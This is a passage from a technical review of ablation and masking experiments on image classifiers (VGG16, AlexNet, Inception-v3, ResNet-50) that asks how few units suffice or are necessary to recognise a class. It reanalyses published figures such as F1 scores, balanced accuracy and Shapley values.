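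The grid in the conference version uses powers of two up to 2,048 for the numbers of both positive-influence and negative-influence units. With no negative-influence units, F1 is 0 for one or two positive units and rises to 0.39 for eight, 0.76 for sixteen and 0.84 for thirty-two. These values are close to those in the first grid, but the score then falls only to about 0.65 and stays there, however many positive units the mask keeps.

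That plateau gives away the size of the test set, which Leino and colleagues do not state. If a test has $m$ members of the class, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{\text{yes answers} + m}$$

The printed F1 score at the plateau is 0.648401826, or 142/219. A detector that labels everything a member gets exactly this score on a test with 71 members and 77 non-members, since $2 \times 71 / (148 + 71) = 142/219$. The other scores in the grid fit the same two totals. The hits and false alarms in the next table are inferred from the printed F1 scores in this way, not reported.

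| Positive units (α) | Negative units (β) | Share of layer | F1 | Hits out of 71 | False alarms out of 77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.4% | 0.75 | 43 | 0 |
| 32 | 0 | 0.8% | 0.84 | 64 | 18 |
| 32 | 16 | 1.2% | 0.88 | 59 | 4 |
| 32 | 32 | 1.6% | 0.87 | 55 | 0 |
| 64 | 64 | 3.1% | 0.91 | 62 | 3 |
| 512 | 0 | 12.5% | 0.65 | 71 | 77 |
| 512 | 512 | 25% | 0.94 | 67 | 4 |
| 2,048 | 0 | 50% | 0.66 | 71 | 74 |
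| 2,048 | 2,048 | 100% | 0.69 | 37 | 0 |

The counts support the explanation that the detector accepts too many images. With 512 positive units and no negative ones, it accepts every image in the test. Adding 512 negative units removes 73 of the 77 false alarms and loses only four hits.

These results also support the claim about 1 percent, and even a slightly stronger one. A mask of 17 units finds 43 members of the class without a false alarm, while the full layer finds 37. A mask of 64 units finds 55, again without a false alarm. At least on these images, well under 1 percent of the layer is sufficient for this class in the sense Leino and colleagues intended.

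The balance between positive and negative units matters more than the total number. The half of the layer with the highest influence is useless as a detector because it accepts 145 of the 148 images. With 64, 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 positive units, the best score comes from adding an equal number of negative ones, while with 2,048 it comes from adding 512. Too many negative units make the detector reject everything, so F1 is zero with 16 positive and 512 negative units. The ratio of positive to negative units therefore works much like a threshold, and raising it moves the detector from rejecting every image to accepting almost every one.

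This makes the comparison with the full network harder to interpret. The full network is a conservative detector, with no false alarms and barely half of the members found. An expert might beat it because the selected units distinguish the class better, or because the mask makes the detector accept images more readily. A simple control would be to lower the full network's threshold, for example by accepting any image whose pelican output exceeds 10 percent. Leino and colleagues report no such control. It matters much more for the claim that an expert is better than the full network than for the claim that a few units are about as good.

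### How demanding the test was

A precision of 1.0 means little if the test has only 77 non-members. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent has a 46 percent chance of raising no false alarms on 77 such images, yet more than nine in ten of its "yes" answers on the full ImageNet validation set would be wrong. At the 95 percent confidence level, zero false alarms in 77 images is consistent with a false-alarm rate of nearly 4 percent.

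The grid in the first version apparently comes from a much harder test. With only 77 non-members, a detector that accepts everything cannot score below 0.65, yet its scores fall to 0.08 and then to zero. If those detectors found every member, a score that rounds to zero implies at least 400 non-members for each member. That ratio would be consistent with a test on all thousand classes in equal proportions.

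An F1 score of 0.92 on such a test would be impressive because it requires precision and recall of at least 0.85, so the false-alarm rate would have to be below about one in two thousand. The first grid may therefore be the better evidence that a small part of the layer can pick out a class from all the others. But it covers only one class, and the size of its test set is again an inference.

Neither reconstruction shows which images were used for the recall table. They cannot have been only ImageNet's 50 validation images per class, because every recall would then be a multiple of 0.02, and values such as 0.71, 0.75 and 0.95 are not. The conference grid is also based on 71 members, which is more than 50.

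ImageNet's other labelled photographs are mainly training images, about a thousand per class according to Dhamdhere and colleagues. Leino and colleagues may have used some of them. If so, they measured recall on photographs that VGG16 had been trained on, and both the full network and the experts might do worse on new ones. The full network's recall of 0.14 on chainsaws would also be even more surprising.

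### Why the full network missed so many members

The two versions describe different rules for turning the network's thousand outputs into a "yes" or "no". The answer is "yes" if the class has more than half of the total probability in the first version, and if it has the highest output in the conference version. Yet the recall figures for the full network and the influence experts are the same in both versions.

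The two rules should give different results. A pelican photograph whose highest output is 0.4 for pelican is a hit under the second rule and a miss under the first. The full network could have the same recall under both rules only if such photographs were very rare in all five classes, which is unlikely with a thousand classes, many of them very similar. The most plausible explanation is that Leino and colleagues calculated the figures once and later changed the description of the rule.

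The full network's low recall fits the stricter rule better. Under the highest-output rule, average recall over all thousand classes equals ordinary accuracy when the test has the same number of images from each class. VGG16 classifies roughly 70% of ImageNet validation images correctly, but its average recall over the five classes here is only 0.46. The five random classes might happen to be difficult, but a rule that counts low-confidence correct answers as misses would explain the gap more easily.

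If the stricter rule did produce the figures, some of the improvement comes from higher confidence rather than a better ability to tell classes apart. In the example above, a mask might silence units that support herons and raise the pelican output from 0.4 to 0.6. The detector's answer would then change from "no" to "yes", although pelican already had the network's highest output. This effect could be large on the chainsaw photographs, where recall went from 0.14 to 0.71. Measuring it would require the full network's recall on the same images under the highest-output rule.

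This problem affects the weaker claim less. If 41 units match the full network under a given rule, they carry enough of the layer's signal to perform as well as the network does under that rule. But matching the full network is a low standard for chainsaws, because its recall is only 0.14. A class expert that did no better would miss about six out of seven chainsaw images.

### Choosing the masks and comparing them with alternatives

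Leino and colleagues say they chose α and β by a parameter sweep and kept the values that gave the best recall. They do not mention setting images aside for the final test. They also do not say whether they used separate images to rank the units and to score the detectors.

The conference grid has 156 pairs of values, and picking the best pair on a small set of images will overstate that pair's performance. The bias is probably modest. With 71 members, the standard error of a recall near 0.8 is about five percentage points, and neighbouring masks share most of their units, so the sweep amounts to far fewer than 156 independent trials. Picking the best pair could plausibly add several points to an expert's recall, but it could hardly account for the 57-point gain for chainsaws.

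The selection rule is somewhat unclear. Recall alone would favour a detector that accepts everything, so the requirement of comparable precision must have decided many cases. In the conference grid, the highest recall without any false alarm is 57 out of 71, from a mask of 2,048 units, half the layer. A mask of 1,024 units, exactly a quarter of the layer, has the highest F1 score. The statement that the best masks used "less than a quarter" of the layer fits neither of these as well as it fits the 480-unit mask that did best in the first version's grid.

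Neither version reports results for a random mask of the same size, which would be the most natural comparison. Without it, the experiment cannot show how much better the selected units do than other sets of the same size. Many different sets of a few hundred units might do nearly as well, especially in a layer trained with dropout.

The masks based on activation partly fill this gap by showing that a poor choice of 1 percent of the layer's units gives zero recall. But the most active units may be a worse choice than random ones. Many of them probably respond to features that pelicans share with other classes, so a mask of these units could easily favour the wrong class.

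The two versions also report different recalls for activation-based masks, zero in the first and 0.21 to 0.79 in the later one. The conference version still reports zero recall for small activation-based masks. The original zeros may therefore have come from a comparison at small sizes and the later figures from a search over all sizes, though this is a guess.

In the later figures, which are more informative, selecting units by influence raised average recall by 35 percentage points over the full network, while selecting them by activation raised it by 11. Ranking by activation does not account for how units affect the class output, yet it produced almost a third of the improvement. This again suggests that silencing part of the layer can make the detector more lenient even when the units are poorly chosen. The remaining two thirds of the improvement is evidence for choosing units by influence.

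### A control with blurred eye photographs

The first version includes a control that the later one leaves out. The control used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes causes to the retina, from photographs of the eye. In the mild grade, the only visible signs are tiny bulges in the blood vessels, so blurring a photograph can erase them. After Leino and colleagues blurred these bulges away, they could not extract an expert for the mild grade.

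A sweep over many masks might produce an apparent expert for any class. The control shows that the sweep can fail when the images lack evidence for a class, which makes it less likely that the experts on VGG16 came purely from trying many combinations.

This control does not test whether influence found the right units. With the signs gone, every mask should fail, including a random one. A stronger control would leave the photographs intact and use the wrong ranking, such as the ranking for another class. If a mask chosen for herons also detected pelicans well, its units would not be specific to either bird.

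In the same network, Leino and colleagues also compared the influences measured on one photograph with the average ranking for its class. The two orders agreed closely for a correctly graded photograph from class 5, but looked much more random for one from class 5 that the network had put in class 1. They suggest that this comparison might reveal when a network has reached an answer for an anomalous reason, though the two photographs only illustrate the idea and are too few to establish it. The display also showed a band of units with no influence on the output, so some of this network's units could presumably be removed with little effect.

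### What remains of the network around the mask

The 1 percent refers to one layer. All thirteen convolutional layers, the 4,096 units of the second fully connected layer and the thousand output units stay intact. Each of the 41 remaining units still receives all 25,088 numbers from the feature maps. Most of the visual processing happens in the convolutional layers, before the mask is applied.

VGG16 has about 138 million weights. An expert with 41 units in the masked layer still uses about 20 million of them, or roughly 14 percent, if the later layers keep all their units. Most of the reduction comes from the masked layer, which is by far the largest and holds about 103 million weights.

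So the experiment shows that 41 elements can pass enough information from the feature maps to the later layers to support a yes/no decision about pelicans, not that they contain everything VGG16 has learned about pelicans. Finding out how many filters a class needs in the convolutional layers would require masking those layers as well. Leino and colleagues measured influence in one convolutional layer for their pictures of sports cars, but the ImageNet experts they report in the paper all come from the fully connected layer.

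The yes/no decision is also much easier than the network's original task. The intact network has to distinguish 1,000 categories from one another, but a pelican expert doesn't need to distinguish herons from chainsaws, because both count as "not pelican". That alone should make it possible to use fewer units.

### Criticism and follow-up

No independent group seems to have published a replication of the expert experiment, and no published criticism seems to address the masks directly. The ranking used to make the masks has received more attention. Using 100 ImageNet images, Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters from GoogLeNet one at a time, measured how much the predicted class's raw score dropped, and checked how well four measures of importance agreed with that drop.

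| Measure | Correlation with the effect of removal |
|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 |
| Influence | 0.49 |
| Conductance | 0.79 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 |

Influence performs much worse than the two best measures here, which suggests that a different ranking might produce smaller or better experts. Dhamdhere and colleagues warn that the test favours gradient × activation, because removing one filter at a time is close to that calculation. The caveat about their path-averaged version of influence also applies here.

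However, both groups found that activation is a poor guide to which filters matter. It had almost no relation to the effect of removing a filter in GoogLeNet, and it failed completely as a way to choose small masks in VGG16. This finding has the clearest outside support of any from the 2018 experiment.

The closest thing to a follow-up is the same group's work on bias amplification. Leino and colleagues used influence to remove features from trained networks, this time making the cut just before the final layer. The part of the network above the cut is a linear model, so the derivative gives the exact effect of a change of any size. This largely removes the objection that influence describes only small changes.

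Removing the features did not reduce accuracy and sometimes improved it modestly. It also gave lower error on new data than a standard method that penalises large weights during training. This supports the idea that a trained network can work better with some of its units switched off. But the aim was to discard the units that caused bias, not to find the smallest set that could recognise a class.

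## Removing units from trained image classifiers

Leino and colleagues tested their class experts only by keeping units. In a separate experiment they switched off influential units, but they measured the drop in the class output rather than the number of images the network misclassified. Bau and colleagues tested the same units both by keeping them and by switching them off, and counted correct classifications each time. They ranked the units on one set of photographs and scored them on another, so their results don't depend on choosing units that happened to suit the test images.

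### Twenty filters for one scene

The main classifier was a VGG16 trained to recognise scenes instead of objects. It learned from Places365, a collection of photos in 365 classes such as bedroom, hangar and ski resort. It classified 53.3 percent of new photos correctly, compared with 0.27 percent for random guessing.

Bau and colleagues worked on the last convolutional layer, which has 512 filters. For each class, they set one filter at a time to zero and measured the drop in balanced accuracy on that class, where chance is 50 percent. They ranked the filters by this drop and then removed groups of filters from either end of the ranking. The table gives the results for ski resorts.

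| Filters left working | Balanced accuracy, ski resort | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| all 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| all but the top 4 | 64.0% | not given |
| all but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The top twenty filters, 4 percent of the layer, are very nearly both sufficient and necessary for recognizing ski resorts. Alone, they preserve 27.7 of the 31.4 points by which the full network beats chance, while the other 492 filters together preserve 3.5.

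The results were similar for the other classes. When Bau and colleagues removed the top twenty filters for each class, balanced accuracy on that class fell to an average of 53.0 percent. Keeping only those twenty filters lowered it by an average of just 3.6 points.

Balanced accuracy understates the damage. A network that chooses among 365 classes produces few false positives for any one class, so changes in the score come almost entirely from recall. On that assumption, the full network identifies about 63 percent of the ski resorts, compared with about 28 percent without the top four filters and about 7 percent without the top twenty.

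Removing the units also lowers accuracy on some other scenes. Overall accuracy drops from 53.3 to 52.6 percent, a net loss of about 250 correct answers on the 36,500 validation photographs. Only 100 of the photographs show ski resorts, so more than half of the loss must fall on other classes, presumably ones with snow or mountains. Some sharing of units is unavoidable because each of the 365 classes has its own top twenty and there are only 512 filters, so the average filter belongs to the top twenty of about fourteen classes.

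To find out what the important filters respond to, Bau and colleagues compared the image regions where each filter is most active with the output of a separate network that outlines objects, parts, materials and colours. They gave each filter the label whose regions overlapped best with its own. The four filters that matter most for ski resorts were labelled as detecting snow, mountains, houses and trees. Filters that rank among the top four for many classes matched their labels better than filters that matter to one class or none.

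One filter was even a fair airplane detector by itself, although airplane is not one of the 365 classes. Bau and colleagues labeled ImageNet photographs "airplane" whenever the filter's peak activation exceeded a fixed threshold, and the balanced accuracy was 85.6 percent. This test in effect reads out the filter's activation, so it does not show that the network relies on that filter alone.

They found further support in an experiment without removing any filters. An adversarial attack changes the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the network give a wrong answer. In 1,000 attacked images, the filters whose activations changed most were those that had ranked highest in the ablation tests for the true class and the false one.

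However, twenty filters pass on more numbers than a class expert with 41 fully connected units. Each filter outputs a grid of numbers, and the next layer receives 49 of them per filter, or 980 in all, compared with 41 from the fully connected units. But the filters are at an earlier stage of processing, so it is more surprising that so few are enough.

### Balanced accuracy and precision on a rare class

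A score of 77.7 percent does not guarantee a usable ski-resort detector, because balanced accuracy alone does not determine precision. If $B$ is the balanced accuracy, then

$$\text{recall} - \text{false-alarm rate} = 2B - 1 = 0.554$$

and any pair of rates with this difference gives the same score. Bau and colleagues do not report the two rates separately. The table lists four pairs that fit, for a validation set with 100 ski resorts and 36,400 other scenes.

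| False-alarm rate | Recall | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.4% | 55 | 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 56.4% | 56 | 364 | 13% |
| 10% | 65.4% | 65 | 3,640 | 1.8% |
| 44.6% | 100% | 100 | 16,234 | 0.6% |

The all-class accuracy of 2.1 percent narrows this down a little, because it means that the masked network misclassifies about 35,700 of the 36,500 photographs. Suppose that "yes" means that ski resort has the highest of the 365 scores. If the wrong answers were spread evenly over the 365 labels, ski resort would get about 98 of them, and precision would be about 36 percent. The same calculation gives about 57 percent for the full network.

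Assuming an even spread probably makes the masked network look better than it is. Bau and colleagues found that the important filters for a class mostly correlate positively with it, and the F1 scores in the 2018 experiment showed that detectors built only from units that support a class can accept far too many images. The twenty ski-resort filters may also accept too many images, but not all of them, because a detector that accepts every image has a balanced accuracy of only 50 percent.

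The network also loses most of its ability to recognise other scenes when it keeps only these filters. Its 2.1 percent accuracy corresponds to about 770 correct answers, of which at most 100 can be ski resorts. On average, then, the masked network recognises about two out of a hundred photographs of any other scene, compared with 53 for the full network. The twenty filters are enough to tell a ski resort from most other scenes, but far from enough for the full task the network learned, since they can hardly tell a hangar from a bedroom.

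Bau and colleagues also mention that removing the least important filters can raise single-class accuracy above the full network's, with details in a supplement. As with class experts, the reason may be that the detector now assigns more images to the class, and higher balanced accuracy would not rule this out.

### The damage from a single unit

Two years earlier, several of the same researchers had measured the effect of removing single units. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) worked mainly with AlexNet, an older and smaller convolutional network, which they trained on the same 365 scene classes. One unit in its last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

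With 200 test photographs per class, the overall drop is about 146 images. Youth hostels and bedrooms, two of the 365 classes, account for about 76 of them, or roughly half.

The bed unit is not unusual. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest drop was 50 points, for waterfalls. In the three convolutional layers that Zhou and colleagues plotted, removing a single unit never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

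They then removed units one at a time, at each step choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Averaged over all classes, accuracy started at about 51 percent and fell by about 28 points after five removals and by more than 40 after ten. Removing random sets of the same size made almost no difference, probably because other units carry overlapping information.

This procedure measures the damage again after every removal, so it can find pairs of units that compensate for each other's loss. Bau and colleagues measured each unit only once, in an otherwise intact network. But Zhou and colleagues don't mention using separate images to choose the units, and if they chose and scored them on the same photographs, the figures of 28 and 40 points are somewhat too high. Bau and colleagues found that accuracy nearly collapsed on held-out images, so the effect is unlikely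 to be mainly an artefact of selection.

Picking the worst-hit class out of 365 also exaggerates the harm from removing a single unit, because some class will drop by chance. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this fairly well by randomly rotating the layer's outputs, which turns each unit into a mixture of all of them, then setting one mixture to zero and rotating back. Chance would affect the worst-hit class here too, but removing a mixture damaged its worst-hit class less than removing a real unit did. Particular classes therefore depend more on individual trained units than on arbitrary directions in the layer.

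### Whether class-selective units matter

Zhou and colleagues were responding to a paper that seemed to point the other way. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, gave each unit a selectivity index:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean activation over all the other classes. The index is 1 for a unit that is active for only one class and 0 for a unit that is equally active for all classes. If the network relied mostly on class-selective units to classify images, removing them should lower its accuracy the most.

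Morcos and colleagues found that units more selective for one category were generally no more important to a network's performance. They removed units one at a time and measured the increase in the network's loss on test images, which is higher when its answers are worse. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the increase in loss was 0.095, close to zero. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to be less important. Nearly all of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later layers. Results were similar for a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying networks through such units may be misleading.

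They measure damage across all classes at once, which can hide a unit's importance to one class when there are many. With 365 equally common classes, reducing accuracy on a single class to zero lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.27 percentage points, whereas removing a unit that lowers accuracy on every class by one point lowers overall accuracy by a full point. Ranking units by overall accuracy would therefore place the second unit higher, although no class depends on it much.

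Zhou and colleagues measured both kinds of damage for the same units and confirmed that removing more selective units does less harm to overall accuracy. But the more selective a unit was, the more its removal hurt the class it affected most. Selectivity also helped to predict which class that would be. The researchers trained a simple classifier on units from three networks, using each unit's selectivity for every class as input. It correctly predicted the worst-hit class for 38 percent of the units in two other networks, far better than chance.

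The two papers largely agree on the facts, and most of the dispute is about what "important" means. The relevant measure for the claim that a few units can classify one class is how much accuracy on that class drops after removing them.

The choice of measure does not explain everything, though. Two of the three networks that Morcos and colleagues tested have only ten classes, so a 50-point loss on one class lowers overall accuracy by 5 points, which would be hard to miss. If the selective units in the later layers were essential to their classes, some positive relationship between selectivity and lost accuracy should have appeared. Perhaps no single unit was essential in those networks, even to its own class. Morcos and colleagues also point out that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low selectivity index, and that they did not test selectivity for simpler features.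 *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites work by Ukita on one such feature, edge orientation, in which removing the most selective units did more harm than removing the less selective ones.

A 2020 study by Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues, *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, is closer to the 2018 experiment on class experts because it tested fully connected layers. They removed units one at a time from AlexNet and VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG16. Both networks have two fully connected layers of 4,096 units below the output layer. In the first, the layer that Leino and colleagues masked in VGG16, removing more selective units tended to do less damage to overall performance (the correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.43 for AlexNet and −0.32 for VGG-19). In the second layer, the correlation was about −0.1 for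 both networks. Removing some of the selective units slightly improved overall performance.

Kanda and colleagues then looked at 597 selective units in AlexNet whose removal improved the network's overall result. Removing one of these units made the network worse on the unit's preferred category and better on the others. The improvement on the others follows from how they picked the units, because the overall result could not have improved without it. The decline on the preferred category is more informative, and it agrees with Zhou and colleagues' findings.

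However, removing a typical unit from either layer of AlexNet changed the loss by only about 0.05 percent and did very little harm to the unit's preferred category. Kanda and colleagues also tested only on the five best-recognised photographs in each category, which are the hardest to make the network misclassify. Even so, a fully connected layer of 4,096 units does not seem to contain a unit like the bed unit. A pelican expert of 41 units from such a layer may work well even though removing any one of them would have little effect on the network.

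In another test, researchers removed many units at once and varied the proportion of selective units among those left. Layers with a mix of selective and non-selective units classified better than layers with only one kind. This is evidence against discarding selective units, regardless of the effect of removing them one at a time.

Some classes depend on a given layer much more than other classes do. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) trained small networks on three ten-class image datasets and removed a random half of the units in a layer. In a network for handwritten Japanese characters, damage to the first layer lowered accuracy by 30.9 points on one class and by only 0.4 on another. In a network for pictures of clothing, removing some single units improved accuracy on one of the classes. Meyes and colleagues concluded that neither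 a unit's selectivity nor the effect of removing it is enough by itself to establish its importance.

### Scoring filters jointly

Removing one unit at a time can miss units that matter only in combination. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a way around this. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied it to the filters of trained image classifiers. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ filters and $V(S)$ is the network's performance when only the filters in $S$ are working, the score of filter $i$ is

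$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

This is the filter's average contribution over all the sets that it could join, with each size of set given equal weight.

An example with two filters shows how single removal differs from Shapley values. Suppose a network performs perfectly if at least one filter is working and fails otherwise. Removing either one alone has no effect, so both score zero under single removal. The Shapley value averages the loss from removing a filter over all removal orders. The second removal always causes the whole loss, and each filter is equally likely to be removed second, so each gets a Shapley value of one half. If the network needs both filters, the Shapley values are again one half each, whereas single removal gives each filter credit for the entire performance.

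Calculating the values exactly would take too much computation for a large network, so Ghorbani and Zou estimated them by removing filters in many random orders and averaging the drops in performance. They fixed each removed filter's output at its mean instead of zero. In the CIFAR-10 network of Morcos and colleagues, however, using the mean had reduced performance significantly more than using zero.

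"Neuron Shapley: Discovering the Responsible Neurons" ranked all 17,216 filters in Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, by their contribution to overall accuracy. Removing the top ten reduced accuracy from 74 to 38 percent, removing the top twenty reduced it to 8 percent, and removing the top thirty reduced it to chance. Removing twenty random filters made no difference.

This is compatible with Bau and colleagues' finding that removing twenty filters hardly affected overall accuracy, because they chose those filters for one class and from the last convolutional layer. Many of the critical filters in Inception-v3 are in early layers and respond to simple features such as vertical stripes or the contrast between black and white. Every class depends on those features, so a small set of filters can be necessary without being specific to any class.

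For single classes, Ghorbani and Zou measured performance by recall. They first excluded from removal the 20 percent of filters that contribute most to overall accuracy, which left filters that matter to the class but not to the network in general. For each of the four classes they report (carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell), removing the top 40 filters, about 0.2 percent of the total, sharply reduced the network's ability to recognise the class but left overall accuracy intact. Overall accuracy held up partly by design, because they did not remove the filters that matter most to it.

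On carousels, they compared their method with conductance.

| Filters removed | Carousel accuracy, chosen by conductance | Carousel accuracy, chosen by Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 20% |
| 20 | 40% | 8% |

Across the four classes that Ghorbani and Zou tested, removing the filters with the highest Shapley values generally did more damage than removing those ranked highest by single removal, the method that Bau and colleagues used. The twenty filters they removed for each scene may therefore not be the twenty that matter most. But the sample is very small. Ghorbani and Zou scored the filters on 25 photographs of each class and tested on another 25, so the 8 percent for carousels is two photographs. They also chose the four classes as representative rather than at random.

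Some of the critical filters are easy to interpret. One for zebras responds to diagonal stripes. The small set of filters necessary for classifying dumbbells in this network includes one that responds to the shape of a dumbbell and another that responds to people with bare arms, who often appear in photographs of dumbbells.

These scores measure only how necessary each filter is. Inception-v3 stops working once about a tenth of its filters are removed at random, and to save time Ghorbani and Zou counted all contributions as zero once the network had collapsed in this way. A filter's score therefore measures its value in a mostly intact network. The scores don't show whether the 40 filters for zebras could recognise a zebra alone, and those filters almost certainly could not if all the others were removed from every layer at once. The small sufficient sets found by Leino et al. and Bau et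 al. all depend on leaving the other layers intact.

A filter can also have a negative Shapley value, which means the network performs better without it. Ghorbani and Zou computed these values for a network that classifies the gender of faces and makes far more mistakes on Black women. Removing the filters with the most negative values raised its accuracy on Black women from 54.7 to 81.9 percent, measured on photographs that were not used to compute the values. Removing units can therefore greatly improve accuracy, even on new images, at least when the original network has a marked bias to correct.

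### Training methods that spread a class over more units

The networks trained on ImageNet and Places365 in these experiments are all convolutional, with designs published between 2012 and 2016. The results may not hold for vision transformers, a later type of image classifier that combines information from different parts of an image differently. Even among convolutional networks, how a network is trained affects how many units a class depends on.

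Dropout switches units off at random during training. AlexNet usually applies it only to the fully connected layers. When Zhou and colleagues also applied it to the last convolutional layer, removing a single unit from that layer did much less harm to accuracy on the class that depended on it most. The network was 2 percent less accurate overall, and units one layer further down became more important to particular classes, as if the dependence had partly moved there.

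Ghorbani and Zou similarly trained their face classifier with dropout on its filters. It still worked after they removed almost half of the filters, starting with the least valuable. Dropout also made it more robust to losing the most valuable filters, but removing the top 30 of nearly 3,000 still destroyed its performance. Morcos and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for this limit. Dropout encourages a network to store enough copies of each piece of information to withstand losing the share of units dropped in training, but no more. In their digit networks, dropout protected accuracy until they removed about that share of units. Beyond that, networks trained on randomly shuffled labels deteriorated quickly.

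Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they can only memorise, were generally more fragile when units were removed. Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks on the same correctly labelled photographs and compared the five that did best on new images with the five that did worst. The best five lost less accuracy as random units were removed. Batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales activations during training, made networks more robust to removal and their units less selective. Zhou and colleagues also found that it reduced how much removing a single unit could hurt accuracy on any one class.

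## Training classifiers to use few units per class

Dropout makes a class depend on more units. Other researchers have done the opposite, training classifiers in which each class depends on only twenty or even five units. They all fit at least some new weights, so the accuracy of the read-out measures how much information the chosen units carry about the class, regardless of how the original network uses them.

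The earlier example with three units shows how this differs from masking. Keeping only unit 1 gave a detector that accepted both images. Unit 1 outputs 2 on the A image and 1 on the B image, so a read-out that labels an image "A" when the output is above 1.5 classifies both correctly. The network's own upper layer could not use this difference without unit 2. Unit 3 outputs 5 on both images, so no read-out can distinguish them using unit 3 alone.

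A read-out is therefore the more lenient test, since units that pass it may still fail the mask test. Units that pass the mask test must carry the information, though perhaps not in a form that a linear read-out can use.

### Filters needed for each of twenty classes

In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) counted how many filters a classifier needs for each class. They used AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, and photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, which has 20 object classes. They cropped each photograph to the labelled object and worked with the 256 filters of the last convolutional layer. Each filter outputs a 6-by-6 grid of numbers, and they kept only the largest number. This simplification lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 43.2 to 41.5 percent, so the location of a filter's response carries little of the class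 information.

For each class, they trained a linear classifier on all 256 filters and ranked the filters by the absolute size of their weights. They then trained new classifiers on the top filter alone, the top two, and so on, for 17 set sizes in all. They scored each classifier by average precision, which is the precision averaged over all levels of recall when the test images are ranked by the classifier's score. Average precision requires no threshold, and a random ranking scores roughly the class's share of the images.

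The table gives the smallest tested number of filters that reached 50 or 90 percent of the score obtained with all 256 filters. "Fine-tuned" means the network was trained further on the PASCAL classes.

| Class | 50%, ImageNet training only | 90%, ImageNet training only | 50%, fine-tuned | 90%, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 | 1 | 10 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| TV | 2 | 25 | 2 | 20 |
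| Car | 3 | 30 | 2 | 25 |
| Dog | 2 | 30 | 3 | 35 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 | 1 | 30 |
| Chair | 5 | 35 | 3 | 35 |
| Bottle | 10 | 35 | 5 | 30 |
| Motorbike | 3 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Bus | 10 | 40 | 5 | 35 |
| Aeroplane | 15 | 40 | 10 | 35 |
| Horse | 10 | 45 | 15 | 30 |
| Plant | 10 | 45 | 5 | 35 |
| Train | 10 | 45 | 5 | 40 |
| Sheep | 20 | 50 | 15 | 40 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Boat | 15 | 80 | 15 | 80 |
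| Table | 15 | 80 | 15 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 | 15 | 80 |

Without fine-tuning, the median class needs 40 filters, or 16 percent of the layer, to reach 90 percent of the full score. Agrawal and colleagues single out person and bicycle as classes that need only a few filters, but for bicycle this is true only at 50 percent of the full score, which takes one to three filters. Reaching 90 percent takes 30 to 35, about as many as for a typical class.

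The figure for people is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people are by far the most common class in PASCAL VOC and even a random ranking gets a good part of the full score. Cats are a better example of a class with a compact code, since they are much rarer and two filters out of 256 still reach half the full score for them.

The experiment was partly a search for "grandmother cells", neuroscientists' name for hypothetical neurons that respond only to one specific thing, such as one's grandmother. Agrawal and colleagues scored each filter as a detector by itself and found such filters for only a few classes, including bicycles, people, cars and cats. For most classes, precision dropped sharply even at modest recall. They concluded that the layer mostly uses a distributed code.

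They also compared the 50 most useful filters for each pair of classes and found little overlap, though related classes shared more. Two random lists of 50 would share about ten filters. They count the low overlap as further evidence of a distributed code, which seems odd because overlap would also be low if each class had its own dedicated filters. The number of filters each class needs is better evidence.

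The results for the second fully connected layer are closer to those for class experts. The median class needed about 36 of the layer's 4,096 units, just under 1 percent, to reach 90 percent of its full score. This is similar to the 41 units in the 2018 experiment, although the network, the layer and the test all differ. After fine-tuning on the twenty classes, the median fell to seven or eight units, and a single unit was enough for half the full score in 18 of the 20 classes. In the convolutional layer, fine-tuning lowered the median only from 40 to 35. So the number of units a class needs depends on what else the network has to recognise, at least near the top of the network, where further training changes the units most.

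### Sparse final layers

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, trained a classifier for all thousand ImageNet classes at once. They started with ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network whose last hidden layer has 2,048 units. They froze everything up to that layer and replaced the usual *dense* final layer, in which every class score depends on all 2,048 units, with a *sparse* one, in which most weights are zero.

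They fitted it with the elastic net, a standard statistical method. In its simplest form, for predicting a number $y$ from activations $X$ over $N$ images, it finds the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2N}\lVert X\theta + \theta_0 - y\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\Big(\tfrac{1-\rho}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2 + \rho\lVert\theta\rVert_1\Big)$$

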